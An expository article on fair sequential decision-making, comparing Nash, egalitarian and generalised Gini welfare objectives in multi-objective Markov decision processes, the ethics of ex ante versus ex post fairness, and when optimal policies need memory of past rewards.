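# Why fair sequential decisions can require memory: history-dependent policies under Nash, egalitarian and other nonlinear welfare objectives

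## Decision processes with several affected parties and the welfare functions that score them

Many automated systems repeatedly make the same kind of decision for several people at once. A delivery company's routing software serves some districts sooner than others every day, and a health programme with a small staff chooses which patients to call each week. Sequential decision theory treats such problems as a search for a good policy, a rule for choosing actions as events unfold, and grades each policy by the rewards that follow. When the actions affect several people, each person has a separate stream of rewards, and the designer has to combine the streams into one score. The simplest way is to add them up, and a policy that maximises the sum needs no record of who received what. Designers who care about balance use other scores, such as the product of what the parties receive or the amount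 that goes to the worst-off. Under many of these scores, the right action today depends on how well each party has done so far.

### States, actions and a reward for each party

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a numerical reward for every move. The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) use finite sets of states and actions and discrete time steps, a setting in which many of the interesting phenomena already appear.

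A run of the process produces a sequence of rewards $r_1, r_2, r_3, \dots$. The usual objective is the expected value of their discounted sum $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If the process stops after a fixed number of steps, $\gamma$ can equal 1.

The version with several parties, which the literature calls a multi-objective MDP, changes only the reward. Each step now yields a vector $\mathbf{r}_t$ with one number per party, and a whole run yields the return vector

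$$\mathbf{G} = \sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} \mathbf{r}_t .$$

The formalism is older than its use for fairness, and the entries of the vector need not belong to different people. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) object to papers that treat one person's competing aims as rival agents. They do accept treating each person's interest as an objective when a single decision-maker cares about other people, which is the case relevant to fairness.

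Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) give a small example in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*. A robot taxi serves neighbourhoods A and B, and its state is its current neighbourhood. A ride in A earns (1, 0), a ride in B earns (0, 1), and crossing empty between them takes one step and earns nothing. The taxi starts in A with three steps left and no discounting. It can earn (3, 0) by staying in A, (0, 2) by crossing immediately, or (1, 1) by serving one ride in A, crossing, and serving one in B.

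None of these vectors is at least as good as another for both neighbourhoods, so the vectors alone do not settle which plan is best. The designer needs a welfare function, which turns one number per party into a single score. If that function is a weighted sum, no choice of weights selects the balanced plan. With weight $w$ on A and $1-w$ on B, the balanced plan always scores 1 and staying in A scores $3w$. Staying in A therefore beats the balanced plan when $3w$ is above 1. Otherwise, crossing at once beats it, because it scores $2(1-w)$, which is then at least 4/3. A designer who wants (1, 1) therefore needs a welfare function that is not a weighted sum.

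### What a policy may depend on

At step $t$ the decision-maker has seen a history of all the states, actions and rewards so far. A history-dependent policy may use all of it. A time-dependent policy uses only the current state and the number of steps taken or remaining, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. Any of these policies may be randomized, which means it assigns probabilities to actions instead of choosing one outright. The classes are nested, since a policy may ignore information it is allowed to use.

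In the taxi example, the balanced plan serves a ride in A at the first step and leaves A at the second. A simple timetable of actions can carry out this plan, but a deterministic stationary policy cannot, because it takes the same action whenever the taxi is in A.

Larger policy classes are harder to use in practice. Grand-Clément points out that a history-dependent policy may, in the worst case, require a record of everything that has happened, which makes it hard to store and deploy. Randomised policies are also harder to explain. For example, if the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments, somebody has to explain to doctors why the drug was chosen at random.

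Many papers call any policy outside the stationary class "non-stationary", so the word can mean either a policy that varies with time or one that depends on past rewards. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, study policies that vary with time, for reasons unrelated to fairness. When an algorithm makes a small error at each round of computation, these policies carry a better guarantee than stationary ones, by as much as a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Peng and colleagues use the same word for policies that depend on accumulated reward, the part of the return vector that the parties have received so far. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, apply it to policies that alternate according to the time step, and note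 separately that a policy may also gain from looking at past rewards. The difference matters in practice because a policy needs little memory to track time but may need much more to track what each party has received.

### Why a single reward needs no memory

With one reward, the decision-maker can ignore the past and plan from the current state alone. Suppose that after $t$ steps the discounted rewards so far add up to $C$. Under any plan, the total will be $C + \gamma^t F$, where $F$ is the still uncertain discounted reward from here on. Expectation is linear, so the expected total is $C + \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[F]$. Since $C$ is the same for every plan, the best plan is the one that maximises $\mathbb{E}[F]$. By the Markov assumption, the probabilities of future events depend on the past only through the current state, so a plan that is optimal from a given state is optimal whatever rewards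 came before.

This is Bellman's principle, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, and it leads to an equation for the best achievable value $V^*(s)$ from each state:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr).$$

With an infinite horizon and fixed odds and rewards, the problem looks the same at every step, so the best policy need not depend on the date either. Roijers and colleagues state the resulting theorem that an MDP with a single additive reward and an infinite horizon always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. With a deadline, the best policy is in general time-dependent, since repairing a machine may be worthwhile with ten steps to go but wasteful with one. This is a mild complication, because one can include the time left in the state and treat "machine worn, one step left" as a separate state.

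The argument depends on the total being a sum. If a nonlinear function is applied to that total, past rewards no longer cancel out. With a square root, for example, a further reward of 7 raises the value from 3 to 4 for someone who already has 9, but from 0 to about 2.65 for someone who has nothing. Hayes and colleagues point out that nonlinear functions do not distribute over past and future returns, so the usual Bellman equation is invalid when the function applies to the returns of each run.

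### The power means

Most of the welfare functions in this field belong to one family. For $n$ parties with positive returns $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the power mean with parameter $p$ is

$$M_p(\mathbf{x}) = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, called utilitarian welfare, which ranks outcomes exactly as the sum does. As $p$ tends to 0 it becomes Nash welfare, the geometric mean $(x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n)^{1/n}$, because $x^p$ is close to $1 + p \ln x$ when $p$ is small, so the expression approaches the exponential of the average logarithm. Maximising Nash welfare is therefore the same as maximising the sum of logarithms, which network engineers call proportional fairness. As $p$ tends to minus infinity, the smallest entry dominates and the mean tends to $\min_i x_i$, the egalitarian welfare.

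*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with the plain sum by comparing two outcomes for two users, (10, 0) and (4, 4). The sum is higher for (10, 0), even though one user gets nothing. The table adds a closer pair, (9, 4) and (5, 5), where Nash welfare is higher for the first outcome and egalitarian welfare is higher for the second.

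| Welfare function | (10, 0) | (4, 4) | (9, 4) | (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, p = 1 | 5 | 4 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Nash, p → 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Egalitarian, p → −∞ | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

For $p$ between 0 and 1, the outcome (10, 0) scores $10 \cdot 2^{-1/p}$, which falls below 4 once $p$ drops under about 0.76. A modest departure from the sum is therefore enough to reverse the ranking in this example. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, warn that a small change in $p$ can also change the optimal policy dramatically. They propose computing a small set of policies that includes a near-optimal one for every $p$ up to 1, and showing decision-makers how each policy affects each party.

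The choice of $p$ is partly a moral question, but it also depends on what the designer knows. If a change of units makes the second party's rewards ten times larger, (9, 4) and (5, 5) become (9, 40) and (5, 50). The sum then ranks the second outcome higher instead of the first, and the minimum switches the other way. The product still ranks the first higher, by 360 to 250 instead of 36 to 25. In *Welfarist Control Design*, a tutorial for control engineers, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build a selection procedure on this kind of test. Utilitarian welfare makes sense if a unit of gain means the same for everyone, and egalitarian welfare if one can at least tell who is worse off. Nash welfare needs neither comparison, because rescaling a party's reward cannot change the ranking. Moving a party's zero point can, so Nash welfare does need a benchmark outcome from which to measure each party's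 gain.

### Transfers, concavity and the generalised Gini function

In this literature, a welfare function usually counts as "fair" if it satisfies the transfer principle, which economists call the Pigou-Dalton principle. It requires welfare to rise when some amount moves from a better-off party to a worse-off one, provided the amount is smaller than the gap between them and everyone else's return is unchanged. For example, moving 2 units turns (9, 1) into (7, 3), which keeps the average at 5 but raises Nash welfare from 3 to about 4.6 and the minimum from 1 to 3.

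Fan and colleagues report that every power mean with $p$ below 1 satisfies the principle. This is true for positive returns and finite $p$, but the plain minimum fails. Going from (1, 5, 9) to (1, 7, 7) is an equalising transfer, but it leaves the minimum at 1. Fan and colleagues avoid the problem by defining egalitarian welfare with a tie-break on the next-smallest return. Hall and colleagues instead use a weaker principle, which the plain minimum satisfies because it requires only that such a transfer never lower welfare.

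Concavity is closely related. A welfare function $W$ is concave if the score of a blend of two outcomes is at least the blend of their scores:

$$W(\lambda \mathbf{x} + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{y}) \ge \lambda W(\mathbf{x}) + (1-\lambda) W(\mathbf{y}), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

For a single party, concavity means that each extra unit adds no more than the one before. For several parties, concavity and equal treatment together imply the weak transfer principle. For example, the outcome (7, 3) is a weighted average of (9, 1) and its mirror image (1, 9), with weights of three quarters and one quarter. Equal treatment means that $W$ gives (9, 1) and (1, 9) the same score, so by concavity (7, 3) scores at least as much. Any transfer smaller than the gap between the two parties gives a weighted average of this kind, so the same argument applies.

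A welfare function can satisfy the transfer principle without being concave. The product of two returns satisfies the principle on positive returns, but it gives 1 to (1, 1) and 9 to (3, 3), for an average of 5, while the midpoint (2, 2) gets only 4. The geometric mean is concave. The two functions always agree on which of two certain outcomes is better, but they can rank gambles differently. A coin toss between (1, 1) and (3, 3) has a higher average product than a sure (2.1, 2.1), 5 to 4.41, but a lower average geometric mean, 2 to 2.1. The term "Nash welfare" is therefore slightly ambiguous when chance is involved.

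The main alternative to the power means is the generalised Gini function. Sort the returns from smallest to largest, $x_{(1)} \le x_{(2)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$, and take a weighted sum whose weights decrease:

$$W(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, x_{(k)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0.$$

The largest weight goes to whichever party is worst off. Equal weights would give the utilitarian score, and putting all the weight on $x_{(1)}$ would give the egalitarian one. With two parties and weights that sum to 1, (4, 4) scores higher than (10, 0) exactly when the worse-off party's weight exceeds 0.6. The function is not linear, because two parties exchange weights whenever they swap places in the ranking.

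A designer who cannot settle on weights can still rule out some outcomes. Hayes and colleagues describe the Lorenz vector, which lists the smallest return, then the sum of the two smallest, and so on. If one outcome's Lorenz vector is at least as large as another's in every entry and larger in at least one, the first outcome scores higher under every generalised Gini function. Some pairs cannot be ranked this way. The Lorenz vector is (0, 10) for (10, 0) and (4, 8) for (4, 4), so the choice between them depends on how much extra weight the worse-off party deserves.

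### An assistant that buys dessert

Fan and colleagues describe an AI assistant that buys groceries for a household whose members disagree about dessert. Suppose the household is Ana and Ben, and that cake is worth 4 to Ana and 1 to Ben, while lemon tart is worth 1 to Ana and 4 to Ben. Over two weeks without discounting, buying the same dessert twice gives them totals of (8, 2) or (2, 8), and buying one of each gives (5, 5). The sum is always 10, so a utilitarian assistant can ignore what it bought last week. Compared with buying the same dessert twice, buying one of each raises Nash welfare from 4 to 5 and egalitarian welfare from 2 to 5.

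If both desserts are always in stock, a timetable is enough, with cake in odd weeks and tart in even ones. But suppose the shop has only one of the two in the first week, each equally likely, and both in the second. In the second week, the assistant sees the same shelf and date whichever dessert it bought before. If the two people's totals so far are (4, 1), it should buy tart, and if they are (1, 4), it should buy cake, which brings both people to 5. An assistant that looks only at the shelf and the calendar will repeat the first week's dessert half the time, even if it chooses at random.

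## Three places to apply the welfare function: expected returns, realised returns, each period

Choosing a welfare function does not yet settle how to score a policy. A policy gives each party one reward per period, in every run that chance might produce. To reach a single score, the designer has to add over periods, average over runs and combine the parties. When the welfare function $W$ is nonlinear, the order of these steps changes the result. Most work on fairness uses one of three orders:

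$$W\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\bigr), \qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[W(\mathbf{G})\bigr], \qquad \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\bigl[W(\mathbf{r}_t)\bigr].$$

The left-hand quantity is the welfare of expected returns (abbreviated SER in the literature), which averages each party's return over all runs and then applies $W$. The middle one is the expected welfare of realised returns (ESR), which applies $W$ to each run's return vector and then averages the results. The right-hand one is per-period welfare, which applies $W$ to each period's rewards and adds up the results. The examples below use no discounting.

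To see the difference in Ana and Ben's household, suppose the shop has both desserts in both weeks. Cake gives (4, 1) and lemon tart gives (1, 4). The assistant could buy cake twice, toss a coin once and buy the winning dessert twice, or buy one of each. The table gives the Nash welfare of each plan as a geometric mean.

| Plan | Expected returns | Realised returns | Per period |
|---|---|---|---|
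| Cake in both weeks | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A coin picks one dessert for both weeks | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| One of each | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The coin gives both people an expected total of 5, so it ties with buying one of each when $W$ applies to expected returns. But in any run the totals are (8, 2) or (2, 8), so the coin does no better than buying cake twice when $W$ applies to realised returns. Per-period welfare is the same for all three plans because either dessert scores $\sqrt{4 \times 1} = 2$ in its week, so it would not change even if Ben never got a lemon tart again.

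Hall and colleagues list a fourth order, which applies $W$ to the expected rewards of each period and then adds the results. If we buy one of each dessert, tossing a coin to decide which comes first raises the score under this criterion from 4 to 5, although nobody's total changes. They also note that maximising the welfare of realised returns may require a record of past rewards, while a policy can maximise the other criteria using only the state and the date.

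### Jensen's inequality and the gaps between the objectives

No row of the table increases from left to right, and for concave welfare functions this is always true of the first two columns. The definition of concavity compares blends of two outcomes, and applying it repeatedly extends it to any number. If run $k$ has probability $p_k$ and return vector $\mathbf{x}_k$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[W(\mathbf{G})] = \sum_k p_k W(\mathbf{x}_k) \;\le\; W\Bigl(\sum_k p_k \mathbf{x}_k\Bigr) = W(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]).$$

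This is Jensen's inequality. It extends to the third column if $W$ also doubles whenever every return doubles, as power means and generalised Gini functions do. In that case $W(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{y}) = 2W\bigl(\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{x} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{y}\bigr) \ge W(\mathbf{x}) + W(\mathbf{y})$, so per-period welfare is at most the expected welfare of realised returns. The gap between those two comes from imbalances that later periods offset. Imbalances that remain at the end of a run and cancel only across runs make the expected welfare of realised returns lower than the welfare of expected returns.

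The inequality can fail if the designer writes Nash welfare as a plain product, which is not concave. It holds for the sum of logarithms, which is concave but ranks gambles differently from the geometric mean. The choice among these three forms can change the best policy when $W$ applies to realised returns or to each period's rewards, but not when it applies to expected returns, because all three rank any two fixed vectors of positive returns the same way.

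### The coin and the split

In the household example the two objectives differ only by a tie, but in an example from Fan and colleagues they lead to opposite choices of policy. One policy yields the return vector (1, 0) or (0, 1), each with probability one half. The other always yields $(0.5 - \varepsilon,\ 0.5 - \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is small and positive.

The coin policy has expected returns of (0.5, 0.5), so the Nash welfare of its expected returns is 0.5, which is higher than the split's $0.5 - \varepsilon$. On realised returns, the coin policy scores 0 because every run leaves one party with nothing, while the split still scores $0.5 - \varepsilon$ in every run. Peng and colleagues conclude more generally that a policy can be optimal for expected returns and have an expected welfare of zero, so an algorithm that approximates one objective has no guarantee on the other.

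The example is more extreme than most real cases because Nash welfare is zero whenever anybody has nothing, so on realised returns even a sure (0.01, 0.01) beats the coin. If both parties start with 1 unit, the coin gives (2, 1) or (1, 2), each with a geometric mean of about 1.41, and the split gives $1.5 - \varepsilon$ to each. The split is then better only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.09. The efficiency a designer gives up for balance in every run therefore depends on what counts as zero for each party.

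### Harsanyi's case for adding utilities

Economists had this argument long before anyone applied it to reinforcement learning. Mongin and Pivato (2018) define an ex ante view as one that considers people's preferences before the uncertainty resolves, and an ex post view as one that considers them afterwards. Applying $W$ to expected returns is ex ante, and applying it to realised returns is ex post.

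Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued for measuring social welfare as a weighted sum of individual utilities, which makes the choice of where to apply the welfare function irrelevant. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, restate the assumptions that imply this weighted sum: individuals and society both rank gambles by expected utility, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is.

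The core of the argument is short. Take a fair coin toss between two outcomes with utility vectors $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$. If society follows expected utility, the toss is worth $\tfrac{1}{2}W(\mathbf{x}) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(\mathbf{y})$. Now take a sure outcome halfway between them. It gives every individual the same expected utility as the toss, so society must value the two equally:

$$W\bigl(\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{x} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{y}\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2}W(\mathbf{x}) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(\mathbf{y}).$$

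Any continuous function that satisfies this equation for every pair is a weighted sum plus a constant. Harsanyi's assumptions require Jensen's inequality to hold as an equality for every gamble, so $W$ cannot be curved.

Harsanyi also argued for equal weights. In a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, he says that a person who judges society impartially should imagine "an equal probability of being put in the place of any individual". The expected utility of that prospect is the average utility of the population.

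Harsanyi's theorem still leaves room for balance, because it sums utilities, and the rewards in a decision process need not be utilities. If each party's utility is the logarithm of its total reward, then Harsanyi's sum is $\mathbb{E}[\sum_i \ln G_i]$, which is an expected welfare of realised returns. A planner who accepts the theorem may then still have good reason to favour whoever has received less. The theorem does exclude any further preference for equality once the numbers already measure how much each party gains.

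### The case for fair chances

Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's assumptions in 1967 with an example that Epstein and Segal retell. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A, or it can toss a coin to decide who gets it. Giving the good to A, (1, 0), and giving it to B, (0, 1), are equally good for society, so Harsanyi's assumptions imply that the coin toss is exactly as good as giving it to A. Many people think the coin toss is better, because it gives B a chance.

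In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) use the case of one donated kidney and two patients with equal claims to it. They trace the conflict to a condition they call State Dominance, under which one option is at least as good as another overall if its outcome is at least as good however chance turns out. Whoever wins a lottery for the kidney, one patient gets it and the other doesn't, so State Dominance rules out preferring the lottery to giving the kidney directly to one of them. Anyone who thinks that people deserve what Diamond called a "fair shake" has to give up the condition or describe the outcomes differently.

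The welfare of expected returns violates the condition. Under Nash welfare, it is 0 for giving the kidney to a named patient and 0.5 for tossing a coin. The expected welfare of realised returns is 0 for both policies, and also for throwing the kidney away. This last result is odd, but it disappears if the designer measures returns from a baseline at which both patients already have something.

Epstein and Segal formalise Diamond's view. They drop the assumption that society follows expected utility. Instead, they require that when society is indifferent between two options and some individuals disagree about which is better, a 50-50 lottery over the two is strictly better than either. They also require that swapping the probabilities of two equally good options makes no difference. Together with continuity and respect for unanimous preferences, these conditions imply that social welfare is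 a quadratic function of the individuals' expected utilities, curved to favour mixtures. For two parties with positive returns, the product of expected returns is such a function. For three parties the product is cubic, so the theorem supports the ex ante view in general but supports Nash welfare only for two parties.

Expected returns also have a practical justification, which does not depend on valuing chances for their own sake. If the same parties face the same decision many times, their luck tends to even out. Suppose the coin in Fan and colleagues' example is tossed repeatedly for the same two parties, and $W$ applies to their totals. The expected Nash welfare per toss is 0 after one toss, 0.25 after two, about 0.47 after ten and about 0.497 after a hundred. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the split is better for short series, but the coin is better by a hundred tosses. Peng and colleagues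 accept that expected returns make sense for repeated decisions, but note that using them does not optimise the welfare of any particular run.

Evening out returns over time works only if the same people come back. A hospital that tosses a coin for every kidney will treat its patients evenly on average, but a patient who loses the toss gains nothing when a stranger wins one next month.

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, also apply welfare to expected returns, and show that Nash welfare is the only measure, up to rescaling, that satisfies four axioms. Under one of these axioms, the ranking of two policies may depend only on the ratio of each party's expected returns under them. Two policies that give each party the same expected return must then tie, so a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is exactly as good as a certain (0.5, 0.5). Because this axiom assumes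 the ex ante view, the theorem cannot justify that view, but it gives someone who already accepts it a reason to choose Nash welfare.

### The case for fair outcomes

Fan and colleagues choose realised returns because they do not want to call a policy fair when it is unfair in every run and balanced only on average. For example, a delivery company that picks a district at random each year and neglects it until December would pass a test based on expected returns, even though one district is poorly served every year.

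The economist Marc Fleurbaey develops the objection further in *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009), a working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2010. He imagines a change in climate that will either benefit high latitudes and harm low ones, or do the reverse. Either way, well-being will be distributed much worse than it would have been without the change. But everyone has a chance of gaining, so nobody's expected well-being falls. Under an ex ante criterion, the change is therefore harmless, even though each of its possible results is a disaster under the same criterion.

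The choice between the coin and the split has the same structure. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the coin beats a sure (0.45, 0.45) when the welfare function is applied to expected returns, but the same function gives the coin's result 0 whichever side lands. Fleurbaey asks what a fully informed adviser who shared the planner's values would recommend. The adviser would recommend the split whichever way the coin was going to fall, and the planner can work this out before the toss. This seems a strong argument against using expected returns when there is only one run and the good can be divided.

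It has less force against Diamond's example, where the good is indivisible and all the options end in equally unequal outcomes. Fleurbaey replies that if a fair lottery matters, then losing after one is a better outcome than losing without one, and the utility numbers have left something out. The philosopher John Broome likewise proposed counting fairness as part of the outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson partly agree, but point out that someone still has to say how to redescribe the outcomes without contradiction. Their preferred theory lets people value chances directly, so that a 50% chance of a kidney can be worth more than half the value of a kidney.

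A designer who mainly wants good outcomes can use a simpler compromise and find the policies with the highest expected welfare of realised returns, then break ties by choosing one with the highest welfare of expected returns. The hospital would toss its coin, but the designer would never accept a worse set of outcomes to get a fairer lottery. This rule still violates State Dominance, but only among policies that tie on realised welfare.

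Fleurbaey also criticises the usual ex post criteria. Suppose two parties always receive equal amounts, and they can have either a coin toss between (1, 1) and (4, 4) or a sure (2.4, 2.4). Each expects 2.5 from the toss. If expected return correctly measures each party's interest, both are better off with the toss, and there is no inequality to object to. Yet the expected sum of logarithms is higher for the sure outcome, because the logarithm penalises risk as well as inequality.

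Fleurbaey's remedy is to convert each outcome into the equal amount per person that would be just as good, then average those amounts over the possible outcomes. For Nash welfare this amount is the geometric mean, so the toss scores 2.5 and the sure outcome 2.4. A designer who wants to maximise expected Nash welfare without adding risk aversion that the parties do not share should therefore use the geometric mean, even though the logarithm is often more convenient.

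The remedy can also make the planner reject a gamble that raises one person's expected return and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Suppose Ann can swap a sure 2 for an even chance of 5 or 0, while Bob has 2 whatever happens. Ann's expected return rises to 2.5, but expected Nash welfare falls from 2 to about 1.58, so the planner refuses the swap. If Ann were the only person, the planner would accept it. Fleurbaey proves that a planner who respects dominance and also approves every gamble of this kind must use a weighted sum of utilities. Because the planner's decision depends on people the gamble does not affect, the fortunes of people who have already died can also change how the planner ranks risks for the living.

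### Equality in every period

Per-period welfare has a different rationale: some shortages must be relieved at once rather than compensated for later. Hall and colleagues note that people may find per-period welfare easier to accept and understand than balance over time, which may leave a household in the dark while its neighbour's lights are on.

Their example of a shared task shows that judging each period separately can lead the planner to choose a plan that is worse for both agents. Two agents face a task twice. Each time, one agent can do it alone at a cost of 10, or they can share it at a cost of 8 each. If the planner minimises the larger of the two agents' costs in each period, it chooses sharing both times, because 8 is less than 10. Over both periods, sharing costs each agent 16, while taking turns would cost each of them 10.

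Hall and colleagues also simulated a transit operator with 13 buses, four of them spare, serving a city and a suburb for a week while demand in the city varied at random. The operator aimed to protect whichever zone's waiting time the spare buses reduced less. Applying the welfare function each period kept the zones' gains level each day, but both zones ended with smaller total gains than under the other objectives. When the operator used expected returns, it nearly equalised the zones' gains in a typical week, when about a quarter of the days had high demand, but left a large gap in a week when demand was high every day. When it used realised returns, it tracked earlier gains and kept the final gap much smaller in both weeks.

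No objective suits all of these cases. The choice depends largely on whether the same parties return and whether later rewards can make up for earlier losses. The length of a period is also a choice.

| Objective | What has to be balanced | Cases it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare of expected returns | Each party's prospects before chance acts | The same parties facing many runs; an indivisible good, when a fair chance matters in itself | Every single run may be lopsided |
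| Expected welfare of realised returns | Each party's total in every run | A single long run, or new parties in each run, when later rewards can compensate for earlier losses | No credit for a fair lottery |
| Per-period welfare | The rewards within each period | Needs that cannot wait, such as food or electricity | Everyone may end with a lower total |

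## When the current state is enough to choose well and when it is not

Whether a policy needs memory depends on where the designer applies the welfare function. The table shows the information an optimal policy may need when the horizon is infinite and all parties share one discount factor. With a deadline, the policy also needs the number of steps remaining.

| Objective | If the policy may randomise | If it may not |
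|---|---|---|
| Per-period welfare | Current state | Current state |
| Welfare of expected returns | Current state | Current state and date, sometimes more of the history |
| Expected welfare of realised returns | Current state, date and accumulated rewards | The same |

Per-period welfare is the easy case because the welfare of each period's rewards is a single number, and the objective adds these numbers up. Bellman's principle therefore applies to them as it does to any other reward. Given the current state, a party's losses last year don't affect the best action today.

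### A choice that depends on earlier luck

Fan and colleagues give an example in which forgetting the past makes the outcome much worse. One of $n$ parties, chosen uniformly at random, first receives a reward of 1. The agent then picks one party to leave out, and every other party receives 1. The state when the agent chooses is the same no matter who received the first reward.

With two parties there are four possible outcomes:

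| | Agent leaves out A | Agent leaves out B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance favoured A | (1, 1), Nash welfare 1 | (2, 0), Nash welfare 0 |
| Chance favoured B | (0, 2), Nash welfare 0 | (1, 1), Nash welfare 1 |

A stationary policy leaves out A with a fixed probability $p$, regardless of who received the first reward. Its expected Nash welfare is $\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$ for every $p$. A policy that remembers who received the first reward leaves out that recipient and always achieves a Nash welfare of 1.

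The argument for $n$ parties is the same. If the agent leaves out the lucky party, everyone ends with 1. If it leaves out anyone else, that party ends with nothing and Nash welfare is 0. A stationary policy that leaves out party $i$ with probability $p_i$ therefore has expected Nash welfare

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\, p_i = \frac{1}{n}.$$

With a hundred parties, that is one per cent of what a policy with memory achieves. Letting the policy depend on the time step does not help either, because the choice always comes at the same step.

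As with the coin and the split, much of this loss arises because a party can end with nothing. If everyone instead starts with 1 unit, the right choice leaves everyone with 2, while a wrong one leaves one party with 3, another with 1 and the rest with 2. With ten parties, the expected Nash welfare is about 1.95 for a stationary policy and 2 for a policy with memory. Under egalitarian welfare the loss stays large. A stationary policy scores $1 + 1/n$, so with many parties it loses nearly half of the achievable welfare. Memory improves the score under both objectives, but the improvement under Nash welfare can be tiny when nobody risks ending with nothing.

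More generally, memory is useful when two histories lead to the same state but with totals that make different actions best. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the generalised Gini function with two parties and weights $w_1 > w_2$. One step remains, and either party can receive a reward of 1. If the totals so far are (10, 2), rewarding the second party gives (10, 3), which scores $3w_1 + 10w_2$. Rewarding the first gives (11, 2), which scores $2w_1 + 11w_2$, and this is lower by $w_1 - w_2$. If the totals are (2, 10), rewarding the first party scores higher.

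Both histories must also be possible at the same date. If the environment involves no chance, each deterministic policy produces exactly one run, and a timetable of actions can reproduce it. Randomising cannot improve on the best timetable, because the expected welfare of a randomised policy is an average over runs, and at least one of those runs scores at least as well as the average. An optimal policy in such an environment therefore needs no memory beyond the date. A policy needs to look at past rewards only when they depend on chance outcomes that the current state does not record.

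### Expected returns depend only on visit frequencies

In the $n$-party example, the current state is enough to choose well if welfare is computed from expected returns. If the agent chooses whom to leave out uniformly at random, each party expects $1/n$ from the initial draw and $(n-1)/n$ from the agent's choice, for a total of 1. The Nash welfare is therefore 1, and no policy can do better because the rewards always sum to $n$. The same policy scores only $1/n$ when welfare is computed from realised returns.

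This is an instance of a general result. With an infinite horizon and a shared discount factor, a stationary randomised policy can match the expected return vector of any policy, however much history that policy uses. The proof works with discounted visit frequencies. For a policy $\pi$, let

$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a),$$

which counts how often $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. If $\mathbf{r}(s,a)$ is the average reward vector for that action in that state, the expected return vector is

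$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}] = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, \mathbf{r}(s,a).$$

Two policies with the same visit frequencies therefore have the same expected returns for every party. Now write $y(s) = \sum_a x(s,a)$ for the frequency of visits to $s$, and define a stationary policy that takes each action in the proportion in which $\pi$ takes it overall:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{y(s)}.$$

In states that $\pi$ never visits, $\pi'$ can do anything. To see that $\pi'$ has the same visit frequencies as $\pi$, note that a visit to $s'$ is either the start of the run or the result of a move from another visit. If $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$, then

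$$y(s') = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} y(s)\, \pi'(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a).$$

The visit frequencies of $\pi'$ satisfy the same equations. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, these equations have only one solution, so the two policies match in how often they visit each state and take each action.

With a deadline, the same construction works separately at each step and yields a time-dependent policy. Mandal and Gan use this version to turn visit frequencies into policies. They also use the convexity of the set of possible visit frequencies, which makes it practical to maximise the Nash, egalitarian or generalised Gini welfare of expected returns when the model is known.

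The proof does not depend on the shape of the welfare function, so the result holds for every function of expected returns. It does require a shared discount factor, because every party's return is computed from the same table of frequencies. When rewards have different discount factors, *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that there may be no stationary policy close to optimal.

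Visit frequencies do not show how rewards combine within a run. *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) describes mixture policies, which draw one of several policies at the start and follow it to the end. A mixture's visit frequencies are the weighted averages of its components' frequencies, so a single policy that draws afresh at each step can reproduce them. In Ana and Ben's household, for example, tossing a coin each week gives the same expected totals as tossing once for both weeks. But separate tosses reach (5, 5) half the time, which raises the score on realised returns from 4 to 4.5.

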